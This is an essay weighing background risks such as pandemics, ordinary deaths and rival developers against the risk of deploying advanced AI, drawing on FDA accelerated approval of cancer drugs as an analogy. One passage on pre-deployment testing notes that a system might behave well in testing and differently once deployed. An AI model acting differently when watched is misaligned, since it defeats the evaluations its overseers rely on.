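# How background risk should affect the acceptable risk of deploying advanced AI

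## What are background risk and deployment risk?

A developer that has built a very powerful AI system can deploy it now and accept some chance of disaster, or wait until it has a safer one. While it waits, wars and pandemics can still break out and people will keep dying of disease and old age. An AI that worked as intended might have prevented much of this. So the acceptable risk from the AI depends partly on how bad the other dangers are and how much the AI would reduce them.

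Most of the writing on this choice concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) describes the trade-off. Delay gives researchers more time to work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, which lowers the risk from AI. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as those from synthetic biology, that a superintelligence could reduce. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks, and to raise it otherwise. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it leaves out how fast the risk from AI would fall. A large risk from AI is not a reason to wait if further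 work would not reduce it, though it may be a reason never to deploy.

Background risk is the danger that persists while advanced AI is not deployed. Deployment risk is the probability that deploying an advanced AI system causes an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines such a catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice* (2020), gave two examples that people could survive: a collapse that reduces humanity to foraging forever, and a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever escape. Deployment risk therefore includes the chance that AI permanently ruins people's prospects but leaves them alive.

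Treating deployment as a single launch is a simplification. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) grants that there may instead be a long series of releases that gradually spread through the economy. He models a single launch because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over to messier cases.

### Three meanings of background risk

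Writers use "background risk" to mean at least three different dangers, and the case for accepting deployment risk looks quite different for each.

One kind of background risk is extinction from causes other than AI, such as an asteroid, a supervolcano, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. McAleese weighs this risk against the risk from AI. Ord told Fitch that for most of human history such risks came from nature, and that the risks humanity poses to itself became greater than natural risks only with the atomic bomb.

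About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, or some 62 million a year. These ordinary deaths don't threaten humanity as a whole, but everyone now alive will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might bring that improvement. In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker bluntly calls extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and says that if the only choice were between stopping AI entirely and developing AGI at a substantial risk of extinction, he would develop it.

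Decker's title reverses that of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if companies built it soon. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, an online supplement to the book, they argue that "now or never", the choice as Decker frames it, is a false dichotomy because humanity can take the time to do the job properly and have the benefits later. They are right that the dichotomy is false, and most careful arguments for speed compare deploying now with deploying later. But that doesn't settle the matter, because some people alive today would die during the wait.

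The remaining danger comes from rival developers. A company may reason that if it holds back, a competitor will release something at least as dangerous, so its own release adds little risk. People in the industry call this added risk "marginal risk". A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, argues that the concept has become an institutional excuse for unacceptable risk-taking. Counting a rival's AI as background risk is also odd, because for humanity as a whole it is more deployment risk. It is background only to an individual developer that cannot control the others.

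### State risk, transition risk and the hazard rate

Background risk and deployment risk build up in different ways. A state risk accumulates with the time spent in a vulnerable condition. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives the example of an asteroid of a given size, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Humanity incurs a transition risk once, by passing from one condition to another. For example, a good map might halve the danger of crossing a minefield, but running twice as fast would not.

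The entry credits the distinction to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which used the name "step risk". Ord wrote of "transition risk" in *The Precipice*, and that is now the more common term in work on the timing of AI. (The idea is slightly older than either book. Another version of the EA Forum entry cites a 2013 piece by Nick Beckstead that already mentioned it.)

Deployment risk is a transition risk, perhaps the clearest one, because its size depends mainly on how well prepared people are when they deploy. Most of the background is state risk, which is a reason to get through the vulnerable period quickly, provided a safer one follows. But some of the background comes from transitions that haven't happened yet, such as the arrival of new biological technologies. Human-made dangers can also behave like state risks. The cumulative chance of nuclear war, for example, grows with every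 year that hostile states keep their arsenals. The EA Forum entry therefore infers too quickly that most existential risk comes from transitions. Its inference rests on associating natural dangers with state risk and human-made dangers, which make up most of the total, with transition risk.

To put a number on a state risk, one needs its hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a harm happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the hazard rate of extinction from non-AI causes is 0.1 percent a year (an illustration, not an estimate). Humanity then has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through any one year, and its chance of extinction over a century is

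1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 percent. The answer is a little below 10 percent because a catastrophe in the later years requires that humanity has survived the earlier ones.

A deployment risk of 5 percent is a single probability, while a hazard rate is a probability per year, so comparing them requires knowing how long deployment would be delayed. At an illustrative 0.1 percent a year, a five-year delay adds only about half a percentage point of extinction risk, though the same rate looks alarming over a century. Individuals face a much higher background risk. In Bostrom's model, the average living person's hazard rate of ordinary death is 2.5 percent a year, 25 times the illustrative rate for extinction. Much of the disagreement about timing is over which of these two hazards to compare with deployment risk.

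### Whose interests count

How much deployment risk is acceptable is partly a moral question. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or will exist whatever we choose, count. Extinction is then terrible because it kills everyone alive. But ordinary causes will kill the same people within several decades, so using AI to prevent those deaths can justify a good deal of deployment risk.

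On the impersonal view, possible future generations also matter, and they will never be born if humanity dies out. Extinction would therefore destroy vastly more than the lives of the present population. Ordinary deaths matter little by comparison because they leave humanity's future intact.

The person-affecting view tends to favour speed because people alive today are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them, as *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's earlier book, explains. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this view throughout. In a note at the head of the forum version, he explains that he had also planned an analysis from the impersonal side but set it aside for length, and he warns that working out which timeline is best all things considered would require factors that the paper leaves out. He also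 defines catastrophe more narrowly than existential catastrophe, as AI killing everyone. This definition makes sense for counting years of life for people who already exist, but it leaves out permanent disasters that people survive.

### Surgery, Russian roulette and the untested drug

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette that critics of the race to build it often make. Without an operation, a patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly rising daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much the later years matter to them, how much better life would be after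 a cure, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

In this example, the disease is a state risk, the operation is a transition risk, and the prospect of a better surgeon stands for progress in AI safety. The example also shows why Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who declines to play roulette is safe, and someone who plays and survives is no better off than before. Bostrom thinks superintelligence differs on both counts, because people are dying anyway and success would leave them far better off.

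In Yudkowsky and Soares's own analogy, a person who feels unwell at high altitude has no excuse for jumping off a cliff and should look for another way down the mountain. For them, the other ways down are ordinary biomedical research, narrow AI tools that speed it up, and preserving brains until medicine can revive their owners. In terms of Bostrom's surgery analogy, they think the patient has other treatments available and the operation would almost always fail. Much of the disagreement over analogies is about these two factual claims, which no analogy can settle.

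The drug-approval version extends the surgery comparison. Regulators accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat fatal diseases. For example, in 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created accelerated approval, which lets it approve drugs for serious diseases on early evidence. The argument is that if humanity is like a patient with a fatal disease, it should accept weaker evidence that advanced AI is safe. The parts of the analogy correspond roughly as follows.

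| Drug approval | Advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Patient | Everyone alive now, on the person-affecting view; humanity including its future generations, on the impersonal view |
| Disease | Background risk, in the sense of ordinary deaths or of extinction from non-AI causes |
| Untested drug | The AI system awaiting deployment |
| Death from the drug | Existential catastrophe caused by deployment |
| Regulator | A public body that can block deployment, or the developer itself where no such body exists |
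| Trial | Safety testing before deployment |

Rival developers fit less easily. Their nearest counterpart is another doctor who will give the patient the same drug regardless.

The drug example differs from the surgery example in two ways. The heart patient decides only for themselves, while a drug regulator decides for a whole population. The surgery example also treats the odds as known, so the patient only has to decide how much risk to accept. A regulator has to decide before anyone knows the odds well, and so must also choose how much evidence to demand. Developers of advanced AI are in that position too, which makes the drug comparison more realistic.

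Several writers, not all on the same side, have used parts of the drug analogy. In a debate hosted by Liron Shapira, the physicist Max Tegmark wanted AI companies to demonstrate safety to an "FDA for AI", as companies in other industries must. CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’* likens AI to a drug with a one-in-four chance of killing whoever takes it, worse odds than Russian roulette, and adds that such a drug would never reach the market. That would depend on the disease. Nobody would approve the drug for headaches, but a patient certain to die within weeks might reasonably want it.

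On the other side, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence* episode, a podcast about the same Tegmark debate, connects his doubts about an FDA-like regulator for AI with his belief in a "Right to Try", the principle that patients should be free to take potentially life-saving medicines before approval. He would still accept such a regulator if there were no better option, because he cannot get his own probability of doom below 1 percent. These objections concern the harm from delay and the regulator's power. The argument from background risk requires the further claim that, because the risks humanity already faces are severe, advanced AI should have to meet a lower standard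 of evidence before deployment.

### Faster development and shorter pauses

Advanced AI can arrive sooner if developers build it faster or if they spend less time testing it before deployment. Bostrom calls the time until AGI is ready to deploy Phase 1, and any deliberate pause after that Phase 2. Shortening either phase by a year removes a year of exposure to background risk.

The safety work lost in that year may differ greatly between the two phases. During Phase 1, researchers can only study weaker systems and develop methods they hope will work on the later one. In Phase 2 they have the actual system, can test it under controlled conditions, and can perhaps use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety improves fastest just after the system becomes available and more slowly later. This assumption is plausible, but it concerns systems that nobody had yet studied,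 and it would be wrong if a system behaved well in testing and differently once deployed.

Bostrom expects the length of Phase 1 to depend largely on technical difficulty and on investment under intense competition, but company leaders or policymakers may be able to choose the length of Phase 2 in some scenarios. Accelerated approval is like shortening Phase 2, because it reduces the wait for evidence about a drug that already exists and doesn't speed up its invention. So even a sound argument from drug approval would support only a shorter pause before deployment, and faster development would need a separate argument.

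## Why do regulators accept weaker evidence for drugs against fatal diseases?

The FDA relaxed its demands for evidence largely because people with AIDS were dying before trials of new drugs could finish. In 1988 hundreds of activists from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) surrounded the FDA's headquarters. According to the agency's own history of the epidemic, they saw the approval process as obstructive and believed patients were dying because of it. According to The Scientist's *Picking Up the Pace*, they wanted the agency to drop placebo groups from trials of AIDS drugs and release promising treatments much sooner. A week after the protest, the FDA announced that it would consider approving drugs for life-threatening illnesses after Phase 2 trials, the medium-sized studies that usually come before the large final ones.

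The agency then approved two AIDS drugs, didanosine (ddI) and zalcitabine, before researchers had finished studying whether patients did better on them. It relied on evidence that the drugs raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. In December 1992 the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* made approval on this kind of evidence a regular route to market. Stavudine, another AIDS drug, received accelerated approval in June 1994 and full approval in December 1995, according to *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*, an FDA web page. *Fighting an Epidemic in Political Context*, a history of US policy on HIV, credits the activists with speeding up drug approval by two or more years.

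### From surrogate endpoint to confirmatory trial

To qualify for accelerated approval, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening disease and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The current law, the U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions*, also requires the FDA to consider how severe and rare the disease is and whether patients have alternatives.

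The company then has to show in trials that the drug affects a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour shrinkage that stands in for what patients care about. For ordinary approval, the FDA wants evidence about how patients feel, function or survive, or else a surrogate that earlier research has validated. For example, lower LDL cholesterol reliably predicts fewer heart attacks and strokes. For accelerated approval, the surrogate only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The case for it can come from epidemiology, from an understanding of how the disease works or from experience with other treatments. (A company can also use an early clinical result, short of survival, that is reasonably likely to predict the final one.)

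A surrogate can mislead even if it correlates closely with survival. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) explains that a treatment's effect on the surrogate has to predict its effect on the patient. The FDA gave an example in its 1992 rule. Doctors had hoped that suppressing certain irregular heartbeats would help heart patients survive. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were more likely to die.

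After accelerated approval, the company can sell the drug, but it normally has to run a confirmatory trial to check whether patients benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. The FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't run it diligently.

The FDA denies that accelerated approval lowers the standard of evidence. In 1992, a critic of the draft rule objected that it let belief replace evidence. The FDA replied that companies would still need well-controlled trials showing that the drug affected the surrogate, and the current law still applies the ordinary requirement of "substantial evidence". The FDA is right that the drug's effect on the surrogate must be well established, but there is weaker evidence that the drug helps patients live longer, which is what they care about. Accelerated approval therefore changes what a trial has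 to measure. It doesn't explicitly allow a less convincing statistical result, which is a separate way of accepting weaker evidence.

### The powers Congress added in 2022

The 1992 rule already provided for quick withdrawal, and the FDA expected that confirmatory trials would usually be underway when it approved a drug. But in 2022 a federal inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. Congress was also investigating the FDA's disputed approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In December 2022 it passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which gave the FDA legal power to require several things it had previously only expected.

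The FDA can now refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is underway. By the day of approval, it must specify the conditions for any trial it requires, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Companies must now report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. Failing to pursue the trial with due diligence is now a prohibited act under federal drug law, as the trade publication Pink Sheet noted. The FDA can also use a faster procedure to withdraw a drug if the company neglects the trial, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence undermines the drug's safety or effectiveness, or the company promotes it misleadingly. The company still gets notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

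Under the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a trial is underway if enrolment has begun, the completion date is consistent with diligent work, and the company's progress gives good reason to expect that it will finish on time. The FDA may make exceptions for some rare diseases. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA also said in another draft that it would not grant accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial was infeasible.

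These guidances don't bind the FDA, and it had still not finalized its main guidance by May 2026, according to *Here's How FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway Has Evolved Since '24* (Anbil, 2026). The agency must follow the statute, but it can choose whether to use most of its new powers. In 2024, for example, the FDA gave full approval to Elevidys, a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, even though the confirmatory trial had missed its main goal.

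### When an uncertain drug is worth approving

A regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error, or false positive) or reject one that does (a Type II error, or false negative). Both mistakes can cause deaths, but patients harmed by an approved drug are much easier to identify than patients who died because a good drug never reached them. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the FDA puts too much weight on harm from the drugs it approves, partly because it wants to avoid blame.

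How much weight each mistake deserves depends on the disease. Suppose that a drug adds ten months to a patient's life if it works and costs the patient one month, through side effects, if it doesn't. If p is the chance that it works, approving it changes the average patient's life by

10p − (1 − p) months.

This is positive if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent. If a working drug adds only one month and a useless one still takes away one, p has to be greater than 1/2. More generally, if a working drug brings a benefit b and a useless one does harm h, approval has a positive expected benefit when p exceeds h/(b + h), so a patient with more to gain should accept a smaller chance that the drug works.

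This calculation compares approving the drug with never approving it, but a regulator can usually also wait for a better trial. In the example of the drug that adds ten months or takes away one, if p is 1/2, approving it now gains patients 4.5 months on average. If the regulator instead waits for a trial that settles whether the drug works, patients in the meantime gain nothing, and later patients gain 5 months on average because they take the drug only if it works. Waiting is better only if the later patients outnumber the earlier ones by more than nine to one.

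Accelerated approval is an attempt to avoid this choice by letting the company sell the drug while it completes the trial. Earlier patients can then get their 4.5 months and later patients their 5, but only if the company finishes the trial.

### Calculating the best false-positive rate

Regulators conventionally design final trials so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) asked what this figure should be to minimise the expected harm to patients. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which assigns a probability to each possibility and a level of harm to each mistake, then looks for the policy with the lowest average harm.

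In their model, n patients take the new drug and another n take a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator approves the drug if the difference between the two groups is large enough. The inputs are:

- N, the number of people with the disease.
- p₁, the chance that the drug works, which they set at 50 percent, and p₀, the chance that it doesn't.
- c₁, the harm to each patient from taking a useless drug. They set it at 0.07 for every disease, on a scale where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death, using US data on the adverse effects of medical treatment.
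- c₂, the harm to each patient from missing a drug that works. They set it equal to the severity of the disease, using US figures from 2010 for deaths and years lived with disability.
- γ, the share of an effective drug's total benefit that patients lose for each extra person per group, because a bigger trial takes longer. They set it at 0.00004.

Let α be the chance of approving the drug if it doesn't work, and β the chance of rejecting it if it does. The expected cost is then

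p₀(Nc₁α + nc₁) + p₁(Nc₂β + γnNc₂).

The first bracket covers a useless drug, which harms the people who take it in the trial and also harms future patients if the regulator approves it. The second covers a drug that works. Future patients lose its benefit if the regulator rejects it, and everyone loses some benefit while the trial runs. Montazerhodjat and Lo choose the trial size and the passing score together to minimize the total.

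For a trial of any given size, the paper's solution amounts to approving the drug if its chance of working, given the results, exceeds c₁/(c₁ + c₂), the same rule as in the simple example. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, so the threshold is 0.07/0.78, or about 9 percent, which is almost exactly 1 in 11 again. The drug started with a 50 percent chance of working, so only quite a bad result would bring it down to 9 percent, and many useless drugs will do better than that by luck. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the threshold is about 58 percent.

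The table gives some of the results that Montazerhodjat and Lo obtained.

| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Patients per group (n) | Best false-positive rate (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

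By this measure, the usual 2.5 percent threshold is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer. The threshold for HIV/AIDS, the disease that led to accelerated approval, is close to the usual one. The severity figures reflect the treatments already available, and by 2010 people with HIV had effective ones.

A later version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2017) reported similar ranges, with 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The *Journal of Econometrics* published the paper in 2019.

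The precise figures depend heavily on the trial size and the drug's assumed benefit. Much of the 27.9 percent comes from the smaller trial, because a small trial is worse at distinguishing good drugs from useless ones. With 2,414 patients per group, the number used for prostate cancer, the same formula would give pancreatic cancer a rate of only about 5 percent. The model also assumes that a working drug removes the whole burden of the disease, but a drug that merely slowed the cancer would prevent much less harm. If the benefit were a tenth as large, the drug would need about a 1 in 2 chance of working, rather than 1 in 11. The general conclusion that the best standard of evidence varies with the disease doesn't depend on these choices.

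### Uncertain benefit and possible harm

The 27.9 percent figure is the chance that the regulator approves a drug if the drug does not work, not the chance that the drug kills the patient. It also differs from the share of approved drugs that do not work, which would be about 22 percent under the model's assumptions.

The model counts the harm from a useless drug separately, as c₁. The case for a lenient standard depends on this harm being small compared with that of the disease. If a useless drug did as much damage as pancreatic cancer, it would need at least an even chance of working to be approved. So the model mainly supports tolerating uncertainty about whether a treatment helps. It gives much less support for tolerating a risk of grave harm, which is the worry with advanced AI.

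A study of heart-failure devices suggests that patients make a similar distinction. In *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues (2023) used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. They used the answers to estimate how bad each kind of mistake would be for patients, then calculated the best false-positive rate for a trial with 600 patients per group. If the device worked, it would give patients an extra year of life, though with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it worked, it would add half a percentage point to the risk of death within 30 days and ten percentage points to the risk of complications.

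The best rate was 3.2 percent, only slightly above the conventional 2.5 percent. These patients were fairly cautious, counting a wrong approval as about 3.5 times as bad as a wrong rejection. By the same calculation, the conventional rate would suit patients who thought a wrong approval was nearly five times as bad. The best rate fell as the device became more dangerous, from 4.5 percent with no added deaths to 2.0 percent with one percentage point of added deaths. Raising the added complications from 5 to 12.5 percentage points cut it from 7.7 to 1.3 percent.

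Patients' preferences varied so much around this average that no single standard would suit everyone. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a cardiac device, the best rate was 9.4 percent. The most risk-averse patients would have been worse off with the device even if it worked, so for them the regulator should reject it without a trial. The FDA and several device manufacturers helped fund the study, and some of its authors worked for manufacturers. The manufacturers stood to gain from a more lenient standard, although the result gave little support for one.

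### Objections to a lower standard

Lower standards can weaken the incentive to run good trials. A company that already sells a drug has less to gain from a confirmatory trial and may lose the product if the result is bad. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo if their doctor can prescribe the drug. The FDA acknowledges the difficulty of recruiting patients and says it may sometimes require the confirmatory trial to be fully enrolled before approval.

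Montazerhodjat and Lo treat the 50 percent chance that a drug works as fixed. But if more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass the final trial, companies would have more reason to test unpromising ones, and the chance that a tested drug works would fall. The best false-positive rate would then fall too, so their calculation probably overstates how lenient a regulator should be once companies have adjusted to the new standard.

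Some AIDS activists also came to have doubts about early access. About 16,000 people took ddI through an early-access programme that began in 1989, while a trial continued separately. The Treatment Action Group, an AIDS research organisation, later noted that the drug's benefit was modest and that it occasionally caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. It argued that a much larger trial would have made the programme unnecessary and produced an answer within six months instead of three years. This is a serious objection to the form of early access that activists had won, but not to speed, since on its account a larger trial would have helped patients sooner.

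A more flexible standard also gives companies more room to argue for favourable assumptions. In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, assuming a 60 rather than a 50 percent initial chance that a pancreatic cancer drug works raises the best false-positive rate from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. This became a practical concern in January 2026, when the FDA issued draft guidance under which companies that use substantial prior information about a drug would no longer have to keep to a fixed false-positive rate. Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, broadly welcome the change but warn that companies could choose optimistic starting assumptions. They want companies to agree the criteria for success in advance and to state their assumptions clearly, so that reviewers can check how much the assumptions affect the result.

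Dying patients can also be exploited. They may accept almost any offer, and a company can charge them or their insurers a high price for a drug that nobody has shown to help. Biogen initially priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year, for example. Karas, in *Redressing the Harm of Accelerated Approval*, notes that people have likened accelerated approval to a social compromise, in which companies can sell promising drugs early if they agree to test them. If a company doesn't do the tests, patients have taken the risk and later patients learn nothing from it. *Unproven stem cell–based interventions and achieving a compromise policy* concludes that campaigns by AIDS and breast cancer activists won early access, but that this did not necessarily lead to the best outcomes for patients.

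This is a good reason to regulate prices and make companies run the further trials they promised, but it doesn't mean that dying patients are wrong to want early access, or that they would accept anything. In a qualitative study that RAPS reported, patients with breast cancer found weaker evidence most acceptable when no alternative treatment existed.

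## How have drugs approved early turned out?

Accelerated approval has probably lengthened patients' lives on balance, but a handful of drugs account for most of the gain. Many patients took drugs that didn't help them live longer, and it often took years for anyone to find out. Nearly all the evidence concerns cancer drugs, which made up more than 80 percent of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. Researchers usually count indications rather than drugs. An indication is one approved use of a drug, such as treating a certain stage of lung cancer, so a drug can have several.

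### Life-years gained by Medicare patients

Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated how much longer patients lived because they could get drugs before confirmatory trials finished. They studied patients in Medicare, the US insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, and drugs for 90 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. An estimated 178,708 of these patients started one of the drugs during its early-access period, which ran from accelerated approval until the FDA either converted it to regular approval or withdrew it, or until the end of 2020 if the FDA had done neither.

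The study compared early approval with a world in which patients could get each drug only after its confirmatory trial. In that world, people who fell ill during the early-access period would have had the standard treatment. The study therefore compared how long they could expect to live on the new drug with how long patients lived in the trial's control group. It left out patients who started a drug after full approval, because they would have had it either way. An excellent drug therefore adds little to the total if its confirmatory trial finishes quickly.

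The model assumes that patients on each treatment face a constant hazard rate of death. Their average survival is then the median divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 1.44 times the median. Suppose that a drug raises median survival from 10 to 12 months. Average survival rises from 14.4 to 17.3 months, and 1,000 patients who start the drug during the early-access period gain

1,000 × (17.3 − 14.4) / 12 ≈ 240 life-years.

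(The study counted only time lived before the end of 2022, so its figures would be somewhat lower.)

If patients on the new drug died sooner than the control group, the same calculation gives a loss of life-years. Naci and colleagues used the latest survival results even when the difference could easily have been due to chance, and assumed that drugs without survival data neither lengthened nor shortened life. They found a loss for four indications and for the lymphoma drugs as a group. Trial survival figures already include deaths from side effects, but the study could not count such deaths for the drugs without survival data. Older patients may also tolerate toxic drugs less well than trial participants do.

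Early access gained these patients an estimated 76,164 life-years, an average of about five months each. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68.4 percent of the total: nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for the most common type of lung cancer, and pemetrexed, a chemotherapy drug given with pembrolizumab. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab both block PD-1, a protein that restrains the immune system, so most of the gain came from a single approach to treating cancer. Early access added no life-years for 41 indications, up to half a year per patient for another 35, and more than that for only ten.

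About 45.3 percent of the patients took a drug for an indication in which it was eventually shown to lengthen survival. A drug can raise average survival without helping many of the people who take it, so the share of patients who lived longer may be smaller. Another 48.2 percent took drugs that didn't lengthen survival, and for the remaining 6.5 percent the effect on survival was unknown. About 17 percent of the patients took drugs for indications that later lost their approval. The results were getting worse towards the end of the period. In 2020, nearly twice as many patients took drugs with no survival benefit as took drugs that lengthened survival.

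The drugs also cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each life-year gained. The cost per life-year ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer.

Some of the study's assumptions favour accelerated approval. It used one large insurer's records to estimate how many patients took each drug for each purpose, and where a prescription could have been for several indications, it assigned the prescription to one that lengthened survival. It also assumed that confirmatory trials would have taken just as long if the drug had been available only through them, though they might well have recruited patients faster. But stopping the count in 2022 probably understates the benefit of drugs like nivolumab, which keep some patients alive for many years. It is hard to say which of these errors is larger, but none seems likely to reverse the sign of the total.

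### Why the success rates differ

News reports have often given a less favourable figure, that only 43 percent of cancer drugs with accelerated approval turn out to benefit patients. It comes from *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024), which identified 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023 and looked closely at the 46 from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up. For 20 of the 46, the drug had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial, but the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63 percent) to regular approval. Ten had lost their approval, and seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

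OncLive's *In 5-Year Span of FDA Accelerated Approvals in Cancer* breaks down the 29 conversions. Seven drugs improved both survival and quality of life, seven only survival, six only quality of life, and nine neither. So drugs lengthened survival in 14 of the 46 indications, or 30 percent, the same share as in the Medicare study (27 of 90). The Medicare study's 45.3 percent is higher because it counts patients, and the drugs that worked had more patients on average.

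*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers the 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from the start of the programme in 1992 up to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, and confirmatory trials had shown longer survival for 34 of those 102, or 33 percent. Another 30 indications had lost their approval, and 34 were still waiting for a decision. Of all 166 indications, about 20 percent have so far had a confirmed survival benefit.

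| Study | Years of approval | Lengthened survival, all indications | Lengthened survival, converted indications only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naci and colleagues | 2012–2020 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 25 of 51 (49%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 2013–2017 | 14 of 46 (30%) | 14 of 29 (48%) |
| Tibau and colleagues | 1992–2022 | 34 of 166 (20%) | 34 of 102 (33%) |

The two studies of recent approvals have almost identical results when the same denominator and endpoint are used. Tibau and colleagues' figures are lower partly because their sample includes older drugs. In earlier research mentioned by OncLive, only 14 percent of cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2008 to 2012 went on to show a survival benefit. Tibau and colleagues also took their survival results from the drugs' FDA labels, which can miss later findings.

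Defenders of accelerated approval object to treating every drug without a survival benefit as a failure. *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), a commentary from the industry-backed National Pharmaceutical Council, points out that confirmatory trials usually compare a new drug with the existing treatment, so a drug that does no better may still work. Companies also tend to run these trials in patients who are less ill than those the drug was first approved for, and it is harder to show a survival difference in people who will live for years anyway. In Liu and colleagues' study, 30 of 48 conversions were for a different use from the original. BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* adds that conversions without a survival benefit are unsurprising, since the FDA accepts other endpoints, such as the time before a tumour starts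 growing again.

These are fair points about what the 43 percent figure means, but they do little to show that the remaining drugs helped. A patient gains little from a slower-growing tumour unless they live longer or feel better. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials in Tibau and colleagues' study had reported on quality of life by the time of conversion, and 14 of those showed an improvement. And if a company changes the use by testing its drug in healthier patients, nobody learns whether the sicker patients who took it first were right to take it.

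### Industry estimates of the benefit

A study funded by Johnson & Johnson gives a much larger total. The company's summary, *Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, reports that 69 cancer treatments given accelerated approval between 2006 and 2022 gained US patients about 263,000 life-years. The National Pharmaceutical Council's commentary gives a plausible range of 148,000 to 368,000 life-years and puts the number of patients at roughly 911,000.

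The industry total is mostly consistent with the Medicare study. Dividing 263,000 life-years among 911,000 patients gives about three and a half months each, which is less than the five months in the Medicare study. The industry total is larger mainly because it covers patients of all ages over a longer period.

Naci and colleagues criticise the Johnson & Johnson study for excluding 47 percent of eligible indications, relying partly on non-randomised studies and not explaining its patient numbers. The study included only treatments with survival data. Leaving out the others would make its total too high only if they shortened life overall. If they had no effect on survival, including them would lower the average but leave the total unchanged.

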